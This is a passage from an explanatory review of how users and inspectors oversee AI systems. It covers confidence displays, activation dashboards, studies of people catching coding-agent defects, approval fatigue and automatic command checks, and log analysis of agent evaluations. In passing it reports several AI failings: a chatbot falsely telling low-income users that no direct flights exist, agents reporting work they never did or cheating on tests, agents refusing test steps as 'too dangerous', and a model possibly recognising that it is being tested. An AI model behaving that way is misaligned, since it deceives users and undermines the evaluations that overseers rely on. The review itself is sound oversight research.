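Steyvers and colleagues tested how well models convey their confidence to readers. In their first experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the models' probabilities.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's probabilities | AUC of people's estimates |
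| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The probabilities contained useful information that the explanations left out. These models are old, and newer ones may produce different explanations, but a fluent explanation can still make it hard to notice that an answer is weak.

Another 179 people read explanations that the models had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers were more confident when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

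To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability. People's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. The family is in a better position, because someone who doubts the $30 can phone the aquarium to check.

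### Words, numbers and highlights

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of having an AI express doubt in its answers. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they wanted. Some people worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For two of the groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

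| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and improved accuracy. Because half the AI's answers were right, the agreement and accuracy figures together suggest that people accepted about half of the wrong answers when the AI expressed first-person doubt and about two thirds when it didn't. These fractions are approximate because the published averages are statistical estimates, not raw counts.

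The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so they were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones. People therefore could not have improved by rejecting only the answers marked as doubtful. The wording may have reminded them to check, though the increases in link clicks and web searches were not significant. Well-calibrated wording could work better, but the study did not test it.

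General doubt had no significant effect compared with plain answers, but it also didn't differ significantly from first-person doubt, so the study does not establish that first-person wording works better. People were also less willing to use the system when it expressed first-person doubt, which gives companies a reason to avoid wording that may be more useful. The people without AI were the most accurate and were faster than those who saw plain AI answers. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, gives first-person doubt as an example but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's users.

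*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied where the uncertainty appeared. Marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Readers may have taken unmarked words as approved. Marks on the relations between pieces of information made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A single rating for the whole output made people less confident in their own final answers. Highlighting the $30 would probably draw attention to the right place, but it could also make the unmarked assumption about residency look safe.

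*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained models to express their measured confidence in words or numbers. The two forms matched that confidence about equally well, so technical difficulty is not a strong reason to choose words over numbers. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words and receiving it in numbers.

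For the aquarium task, the range of possible savings may be more useful than a score such as "60% confident", which would not show whether the membership is worth buying despite the doubt about the youth price. If that price is between $20 and $40, the family saves between $151 and $231. The membership pays for itself at either end, so the family could buy it without knowing the exact youth price.

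### The proposal for an AI dashboard

Confidence is only one part of a model's state. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, much as cars have fuel gauges. They suggested showing the network's model of itself, such as whether it is writing fiction or fact, and its model of the user, such as the user's apparent age.

In one of their examples, a user asked ChatGPT in Portuguese for help choosing formal clothes. Portuguese speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing, and ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned a dress, then switched to feminine ones. The switch would not have been visible in English, although the same assumption could have affected the advice.

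Viégas and Wattenberg called their dashboard proposal speculative and had not tested it. It depends on networks containing readable representations of what the dashboard would display, which they considered plausible but unsettled. They repeated the case for dashboards in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), after building one with colleagues.

### How the user-model dashboard works

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays a chatbot's apparent guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It reads these guesses from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, a downloadable model. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text.

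1. Language models role-played users with known attributes, producing 13,900 conversations. GPT-4 then checked whether the conversations on age, gender and socioeconomic status fitted their labels.
2. The researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" after each conversation about age, with similar sentences for the other attributes. They recorded the activations at the end of the sentence.
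3. They trained a simple classifier for each category, such as "adolescent" or "college and beyond". It computes *p* = *σ*(*θ* · *x*), where *x* is a list of 5,120 activations, *θ* is a list of learned weights, and *σ* turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.
4. The dashboard shows the leading category for each attribute as a percentage, and updates it during the conversation.
5. If the user changes a guess, the software shifts the activations and the chatbot answers again. The shift is *x*′ = *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is the direction associated with the chosen category and *N* is the strength. The directions come from a separate set of classifiers, which changed the answers more reliably than those used for reading.

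The best classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations they had not been trained on. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the chatbot uses it. To test whether it does, in step 5, Chen and colleagues changed each attribute for 30 questions, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user in 93% to 100% of cases. When they set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and claimed that none existed.

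The classifiers also learn the role-playing models' portrayal of a typical user. The researchers instructed the models to generate conversations that "reflect" the user's gender, which invites stereotypes. The researchers dropped a non-binary category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

### What users made of the dashboard

Nineteen people used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They did one task without the dashboard, one with the guesses visible and one with controls for changing them. Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology, so they were not typical lay users.

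After six turns, the displayed guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. A display that called everyone a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees and nearly all were known to be between 18 and 64. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

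The controls revealed more than the guesses. Nearly half the participants found biased answers by changing their apparent identity. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three reported more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Users can make these comparisons without any knowledge of neural networks, and the comparisons address the kind of contrastive question Miller described, in this case why a user got one answer and not the one someone else would get.

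Participants rated their wish to see the chatbot's guesses about them at 6.11 out of 7, and their wish to use the controls at 6.00. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether those guesses were correct. This could mislead them, because a chatbot that correctly identifies a user as a 30-year-old woman can still give her a made-up ticket price. The study did not measure whether the dashboard helped people reject wrong answers.

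### Later tests with lay users

Few studies show a model's internal features to lay users. Most tools that display these features are for specialists. *ConceptViz* (2025), for example, recruited 12 computer science students with experience of language-model research. The main exceptions come from one group at the MIT Media Lab.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half saw a circular chart of the traits that the instructions would probably produce, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree). This group rated the chart as highly helpful (5.98 out of 7), but they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more (5.60 versus 5.13),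 which is a poor result for a safety display that did not improve understanding.

The group's larger experiment was more encouraging. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people chatted for ten minutes with a chatbot and then rated it on six traits. One group saw no chart, one saw a chart that stayed the same throughout, and one saw a chart that changed after every message. The score for a trait was

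*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²,

where *a* is the activations at the end of the user's message and *v* is the average difference between activations when the chatbot expresses the trait and when it expresses the opposite.

People who saw either the fixed or the changing chart gave ratings closer to these scores (a standardised difference of 0.36), and the changing chart worked better. Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

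The experiment's main weakness is that it used the display's own scores as the correct answers. People who have seen a score are likely to give a rating closer to it, whether or not the score is right. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, not copy a single reading. This is a fair point, but the result still shows only that people took in the chart's information, not that they became better at recognising flattery or harm.

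Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, let 14 people adjust a chatbot's activations, for example with a slider from "budget" to "luxury". The chatbot's suggestions matched people's stated preferences better with the slider (correlation of 0.46) than with written requests alone (0.11). Satisfaction and the feeling of control did not differ significantly. A slider can express a preference for cheap restaurants, but it would not help the family find a missing price.

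### Wrong readings, unclear labels and sensitive guesses

A reading can be wrong because the model has misjudged the user or because the classifier has misread the model. In Chen and colleagues' study, the dashboard labelled one man as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. The label was useful because it correctly showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. If the classifier had misread the model, the label would have led him to look for a problem that did not exist. Users cannot tell these two errors apart from the display alone. Changing the setting and comparing the answers can help, though few users will do this for every reading.

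Viégas and Wattenberg argue that even unstable readings can help, as when the cars on a Tesla's screen flicker between lanes and remind the driver that the system is fallible. This works when the driver can check the screen by looking out of the window, but users have no similar way to check a gauge for truthfulness. In *Neural Transparency*, the hallucination score, meant to show a tendency to make things up, was the weakest of the eight scores. The level of hallucination the researchers had asked for explained only 34% of the score's variation. Such a gauge showing "truthful" beside the $30 would be worse than no gauge.

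Researchers and users can also understand the same label differently. One participant in the 2026 experiment asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The display had shown it as unempathetic on every turn. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by the participant, but the participant was judging the replies, while the score came from activations recorded before each reply began. The people who checked the scores for the study looked at instructions written for chatbots, not replies to users.

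For another participant, the chatbot's score moved sharply towards "unempathetic" after a question about retirement savings. The score may partly reflect whether a message calls for facts or comfort. To most people, "empathetic" describes how a reply treats them, so a display should use the word only if its scores match their judgement of the replies.

A display can make users uncomfortable even when the reading is right and the label is clear. Five of Chen and colleagues' participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One said that a poorer user might dislike having to set their own status to "low". Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated this problem and suggested that designers ask whether a reading is true, necessary and kind. Hiding the guess would spare the user's feelings, but the guess would still affect the answer. One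 participant said they would "rather see it and be able to adjust it".

For the family, a guess about income could affect whether the agent mentions the aquarium's $5 tickets for residents on certain benefit programmes. A panel showing "Socioeconomic status: low" would insult or embarrass them whether or not it was right, especially on a screen the children can see. The agent could instead mention the discount to everyone and ask whether it applies, so that the family could correct the price without the product displaying a guess about their income.

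## Oversight: whether users who can see an agent's work catch its mistakes

Most displays of an agent's work rest on the hope that users who can see a mistake will correct it. As Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note, OpenAI's guidance on governing agents lists the "legibility of agent activity" as a critical practice. The argument from visibility to oversight has five premises:

1. The record contains the mistake, or at least a clue to it.
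2. The user looks at the record.
3. The user looks in the right place.
4. The user recognises the mistake.
5. The user acts in time to correct it.

Users catch a mistake only if all five conditions hold, so even small failure rates compound. If each condition held 90% of the time when the earlier ones did, users would catch only 59% of mistakes (0.9⁵).

### Thirty-six people checking an agent's code

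Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured where these losses occur. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a defect that the check missed in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, so passing it did not prove that the code was right.

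One task was to work out what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would expose this error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not.

The researchers had usable results for 71 cases with a hidden defect.

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
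| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden defect in the code | 71 | |
| Some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 | 92% |
| Checking relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 62% |
| Evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Successful repair | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, which brings the total to 28, or 39%.

By far the largest loss came from participants who checked something but nothing relevant. If participants had done some checking in all 71 cases, and the later rates had stayed the same, they would have repaired 40% of the defects by the main route instead of 37%. If they had instead checked something relevant in all 65 cases where they did some checking, again with the later rates unchanged, they would have repaired 60%. A reminder to check would therefore help much less than a pointer to what needs checking.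 However, this estimate may overstate the benefit of pointers, because people who need one may be worse at interpreting what they find.

### Where each premise can fail

This study ensured that the first premise held by showing participants all the code. Agents' records are often less complete. An agent can report work it never did, and an execution trace has no line for the residency box that the agent left empty. A clue can still be enough if the user has the missing knowledge. A family from Washington that reads "non-resident price" beside the $40 needs no further evidence. This only works for facts the family already knows, so it doesn't help with a cheaper membership they have never heard of.

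One objection to the second premise is that people delegate work to save time, and checking everything would defeat that purpose. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

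Records of ordinary chatbot use also suggest that users leave most answers unquestioned. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. This questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. The records do not include clicks on sources or separate web searches, so users may have checked more than the figure suggests. But users who questioned an answer did not necessarily verify it, since asking "Are you sure?" still relies on the system that made the claim.

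Users don't need to question everything if they check when it matters, and several interviewees said they do this. But they judge what matters from what they can see, and a wrong ticket price looks as routine as a right one. One interviewee also said that when busy, they might not realise they had stopped checking.

On the third premise, people tend to check whatever is easiest. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. A display can direct them to the weak points, but in the studies of finished runs, people using highlighted evidence checked faster without clearly catching more errors. Visible failures helped much more. Participants readily identified the fault when the automatic check failed and a comment exposed the problem, but in those cases the software had already found the mistake.

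Recognising a mistake takes knowledge. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect and did not realise what it meant. The share of hidden defects that people repaired rose with their self-rated programming skill:

| Python skill | People | Hidden defects repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginner and advanced groups are tiny, but the direction of the difference between them is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so using agents a lot does not seem to replace knowledge of the task. Lay users would presumably do even worse than the beginners at checking code. They are better placed to check everyday tasks, where they may be the only experts. Parents know how old their children are and where the family lives, though they may be no more reliable than the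 agent on the price of a youth ticket.

Finally, the user has to act in time. In four cases, participants recognised the defect but failed to repair it, even though nothing happened to the code until they handed it over. An agent that buys a membership gives the user less time to correct a mistake. Many purchases can be cancelled, and a product can wait for permission before making any that can't be. This solves the timing problem but again relies on the user's attention, because the user must read the request.

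### Confidence, feedback and fading alertness

People who missed a defect seldom suspected it. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases with valid ratings (79%). Asking users "Are you sure?" before each handover would therefore have revealed few of these misses.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught.

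Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. The share of hidden defects they repaired then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they recognised the defect more often. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the gain.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and participants did no better overall after seeing a visible failure than before (40% versus 39%), so the fading is still a hypothesis to test. It fits older research on automation, in which people monitored reliable machines less, and would mean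 that users are least alert with the agents that fail least often.

### Plans shown before the run

Users can also oversee an agent before and during its work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found at least four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Correcting a plan is attractive because the agent has not yet spent time or money carrying it out.

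The experiment by He and colleagues can be used to test how well people judge plans. Each participant saw six plans, one per task, and said whether they trusted each to produce a correct outcome. Three plans were sound and three were flawed. The figures below come from the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor step in during the run.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
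| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

People trusted nearly every plan to about the same extent, whether or not it was sound. "The plans look nice," one participant wrote.

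Users' trust was slightly more reasonable than it looks. The researchers counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, but the last column shows that the agent usually carried it out correctly. The currency plan was flawed because one step contained two transactions, and the agent could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but a lay user would be unlikely to think of checking for it.

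The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem. The plan was sound, but when the agent carried it out, it tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting people step in during the run raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The aquarium task would probably go wrong in the same way, because "Find the prices, then compare them" is a good plan and no one reading it could tell that the search for a youth price would fail.

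Letting people edit the plans improved the currency plan but, on average, worsened plans that were already sound. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the agent then ran it automatically. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit and step in got 56% of the results right, compared with 54% for those who could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is obsolete, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. People's inability to tell the plans apart is the more lasting result.

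### Watching the agent work

A live view shows users the agent's screen as it works. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 22 people and 16 mock websites, each containing one deceptive design, such as a pre-selected box that shared the user's data. Participants did half the tasks alone. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator. They could pause or skip the recordings but not control the agent.

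The paper states that people were less likely to fall for the deception in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. Its published rates show an improvement in only ten. In four others, everyone avoided the deception in both conditions, and in the remaining two, people did worse under supervision. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could shift a rate by nine percentage points.

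It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the people. The study compared people supervising Operator with people working alone, and Operator was already good at avoiding these deceptions. In an earlier test without supervision, it avoided 11 of them and stopped to ask the user about the other five. People who watched it scored 91% to 100% on the 11, but there may have been nothing for them to correct. The five where Operator asked the user are a better test of human judgement.

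| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-selected consent | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

People did better on four of the five, which suggests that a well-timed pause can help. But most still accepted the needless registration and missed the disguised information.

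Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no deception in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." A family watching the agent open the Family membership might never notice Dual Plus beside it. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its screen, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less time to judge the website.

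### Requests for approval

An agent can wait for the user to approve an action before taking it. This gives the user a chance to object, but doesn't guarantee that they will read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. This rate alone is weak evidence of how well users catch mistakes, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

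The same article reports a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic used these figures to defend its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The article does not report how many safe commands the automatic check blocked in the same experiment, and a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Still, only a very large correction would raise 13.6% to the level of effective oversight.

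Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. People may take plans more seriously because they are less frequent and concern the goal rather than a technical command. In the experiment by He and colleagues, by contrast, participants trusted nearly every plan, but someone else had chosen their tasks, and people have more to object to when the goal is their own. A rejection may mean only that the user changed their mind or wanted something added, so the 39% does not show that people are good at finding errors in plans.

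### Asking for a judgement first

If users accept an agent's work too readily, a product could make them think before they proceed. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes them as withholding information or making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. In the aquarium task, the product might ask the family how much they expect to save. Someone who expected $100 would probably look more closely at an answer of $191 than someone who had no estimate.

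According to *AI Watchdog*, these designs have reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations have in experiments with single decisions. But Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who do not. *AI Watchdog* also describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

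In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

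The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group that answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between them was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the results don't show that either question is better than none. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a company that relied on user ratings would have chosen the question with the worse results.

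In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions group has less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. The same model makes tasks with errors look easier than those without, which is the reverse of the raw results. Accurate feedback may have been coded as inaccurate in the model, in which case its results would support the question about assumptions.

The question "What did the agent assume about your family?" suits the aquarium task because it leads directly to residency, whereas a what-if question about the most important step could lead to something else. But participants could choose from assumptions suggested by a language model. If the model omits residency, the family may overlook it too.

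### Alarms based on behaviour

A product could monitor for signs that the user is not really checking the agent's work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved the defect (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measures of eye movement and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups of tasks, so there seems little reason to make users wear special glasses.

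The study did not test an alarm based on these signs, and building one would be difficult. People who found a defect then had to repair it, so the longer sessions may partly be a result of success rather than a cause. A long pause could mean careful thought or being away from the screen. People also differ so much that Dissanayake and colleagues doubt that one threshold would suit everyone.

For lay users, the product may only need to record whether they have opened the evidence for a doubtful claim. Before a payment, it could display, "The youth price is an estimate, and you haven't looked at where it came from." This doesn't require inferring the user's state of mind. However, the product must first identify which claim is doubtful, and if it can do that, it could put the warning in the answer itself.

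### Interrupting only when it matters

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that users might pay more attention to each interruption if there were fewer of them. Tang and colleagues' participants also wanted to leave routine work to the agent and make important decisions themselves, especially those involving money. They were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable options without asking.

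Anthropic's current design goes some way towards this. An automatic check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In August 2026 the company began making this check the default for most users of its coding agent, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In the experiment, however, the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and users who no longer see routine requests cannot catch what it misses.

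Deciding which steps matter is the harder problem. A check for destructive or irreversible actions would probably stop an unrequested purchase, but it would not stop the agent from leaving a residency box empty. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader rule, under which users would see the work organised by goals and could intervene when the terms of the delegation change, instead of approving each action. Moving from comparing memberships to buying one would be such a change, and replacing a published price with an estimate arguably would be too.

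The form of the interruption matters as much as its timing. To answer "Allow the agent to continue with non-resident prices?", the family has to judge the agent's work, and the easy answer is yes. They already know the answer to "Do you live in Washington?" and are less able to answer it by reflex. A product that asked this question and one about the type of membership would settle two of the main assumptions in a few seconds, and nobody would have to read a trace.

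### Who is responsible for a missed mistake

The most serious objection to visible records is that they can shift blame to users without giving them real control. A company that displays every step and collects an approval can claim that the user had the chance to stop the mistake. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear rules, responsibility falls on users, who are least able to manage the risk. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that giving final approval does not make users meaningfully responsible, because they may approve work they do not understand, a result that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call "an illusion of accountability".

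The evidence on approval requests considerably strengthens this objection. If about six in seven testers approve a clearly dangerous command, an approval is weak evidence that anyone made a decision. In the same article, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. That may be sensible, since people probably take more care when their own systems are at risk, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that they will catch mistakes.

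The strongest argument for letting users review an agent's work is that some mistakes depend on what the user wanted, which only the user can judge. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as the agent worked. For this reason, they expect user review to remain important even as models improve. Even a perfect agent would have to ask whether a family wants weekend prices or an average. Hiding the record of the agent's work would also leave the family with less evidence if they wanted to dispute a charge.

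This reply justifies asking users what they want, but not holding them responsible for everything the agent does. The family can reasonably take responsibility for saying where they live and which membership they prefer. If the agent presents its own $30 estimate as the aquarium's price, the company that supplied the agent is at fault, even if a link to the failed search was on the screen when the family pressed "Approve".

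## How tools for lay users differ from tools for developers and expert inspectors

Lay users, developers and expert inspectors could all start from the same execution trace, but they differ in how much time they have, what they can change and how a mistake affects them.

| | Lay user | Developer | Expert inspector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Can I rely on this answer? | Which step failed, and what would fix it? | How often does this happen, and under what conditions? |
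| Detail needed | Doubtful claims, assumptions and their sources | Every message, setting and tool result in a run | Comparable records of many runs |
| Time available | Usually a few minutes | Minutes to hours for one failure | Days or weeks for one investigation |
| Power to change the system | Correct the request, reject the answer or cancel | Change the instructions, tools or model | Publish findings or, for a regulator, order changes |
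| Cost of a mistake | The user's own money, time or health | A fault that stays in the product for every user | A false conclusion about whether a system is safe |

The differences in the table depend on people's situations as much as on who they are. A developer who books a family trip through an AI agent that someone else built has a few minutes and no access to the agent's settings, much like any other customer.

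The difference in power affects what is worth displaying. "The agent reached its limit of 20 steps" is useful to a developer, who can raise the limit, but a lay user can only try again or do the task by hand. "Do you live in Washington?" is useful only to the family. Research on explanations has focused more on developers. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) quotes the view that much of this research is "driven by the needs of those who build AI", and found few papers that considered how much different users know about AI.

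### Rewinding a team of agents

Programmers often look for a fault by running a program to a certain point, changing something and continuing. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets developers do this with teams of AI agents. In the team studied, one agent plans the work and sends messages to four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The five Microsoft developers interviewed for the paper had been saving all the messages to a text file and reading it afterwards. For one question about a baseball player, that file contained 71 messages and 6,368 words.

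With AGDebugger, a developer works as follows.

1. The developer reads the messages, or lets the agents proceed one message at a time.
2. The developer chooses an earlier message and either edits it or leaves it unchanged.
3. The software returns every agent to roughly its state before that message, including the web page it had open.
4. The agents continue from there, and an overview displays the new attempt in a column next to the old one.

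In the aquarium run, a developer could go back to step 4 and replace "Search the web for the youth ticket price" with "Add one youth ticket in the aquarium's calendar". If the agent then found the price, the problem was probably the plan. If it still failed, the developer would look at how the agent operates the calendar. A single success could be luck, since the same agent may act differently each time. The interviewed developers said they needed several runs to trust a fix. AGDebugger also can't reset other people's websites, so a completed purchase would stay completed.

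Fourteen research scientists and graduate students at the same technology company, all with experience of language models, tested the tool. Six looked for errors in two failed runs and spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. They described the errors equally well with and without the rewind function, although five preferred to have it. The other eight received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer, but only two succeeded.

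The agents in that study were weaker than today's, so steering may now be easier. Participants still valued the rewind function, rating it 4.9 out of 5, because it let them see what would have happened if they had given a different instruction. But if technical users with a list of errors usually fail to repair a run in half an hour, designers should not expect a family to do it.

### Searching many runs

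An inspector can learn little from one run about how often an agent guesses. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the records an inspector needs: the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. It also recommends keeping the human or automated grader's instructions and decision, so that a reader can check the grading as well as the agent's work.

Docent, a tool from Transluce, uses a language model to search such records for a behaviour that the user describes in ordinary language. For the shopping agent, the description might be "used a price that did not appear on any page". Transluce's *Search and clustering* gives an example in which the user selects the failed runs, searches for problems in the agent's environment and groups the results to see which are most common. The user can also refine a vague description such as "cheating" into a detailed set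 of rules, and label some runs by hand.

One search showed that a cybersecurity test lacked software packages that the agent was trying to use. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent* reports that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. An inspector who read only the original scores would have underestimated what GPT-4o could do, and the same could happen with a newer model.

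Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation organisation METR and several other institutions set out a method for analysing logs in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In their worked example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the agent had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed many refusals because models word them differently.

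The method therefore combines automatic searches with reading by hand. Since nobody can read everything, Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing runs that are likely to be informative, such as successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Some agents cheat on tests, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using such tools to find examples. Tool results are also worth checking. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in one well-known safety test included a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was in a test.

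An inspector can also tolerate errors that a lay user cannot. Suppose a search finds 80% of guessed prices and never raises a false alarm, and the inspector knows this from a hand-labelled sample. If the search flags 80 runs out of 1,000, the inspector can estimate that about 100 contained a guess. But the 20 families whose guesses it missed would get no warning, so a search that works well for measuring how often the AI guesses would be a rather poor safety feature.

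### Developers want summaries too

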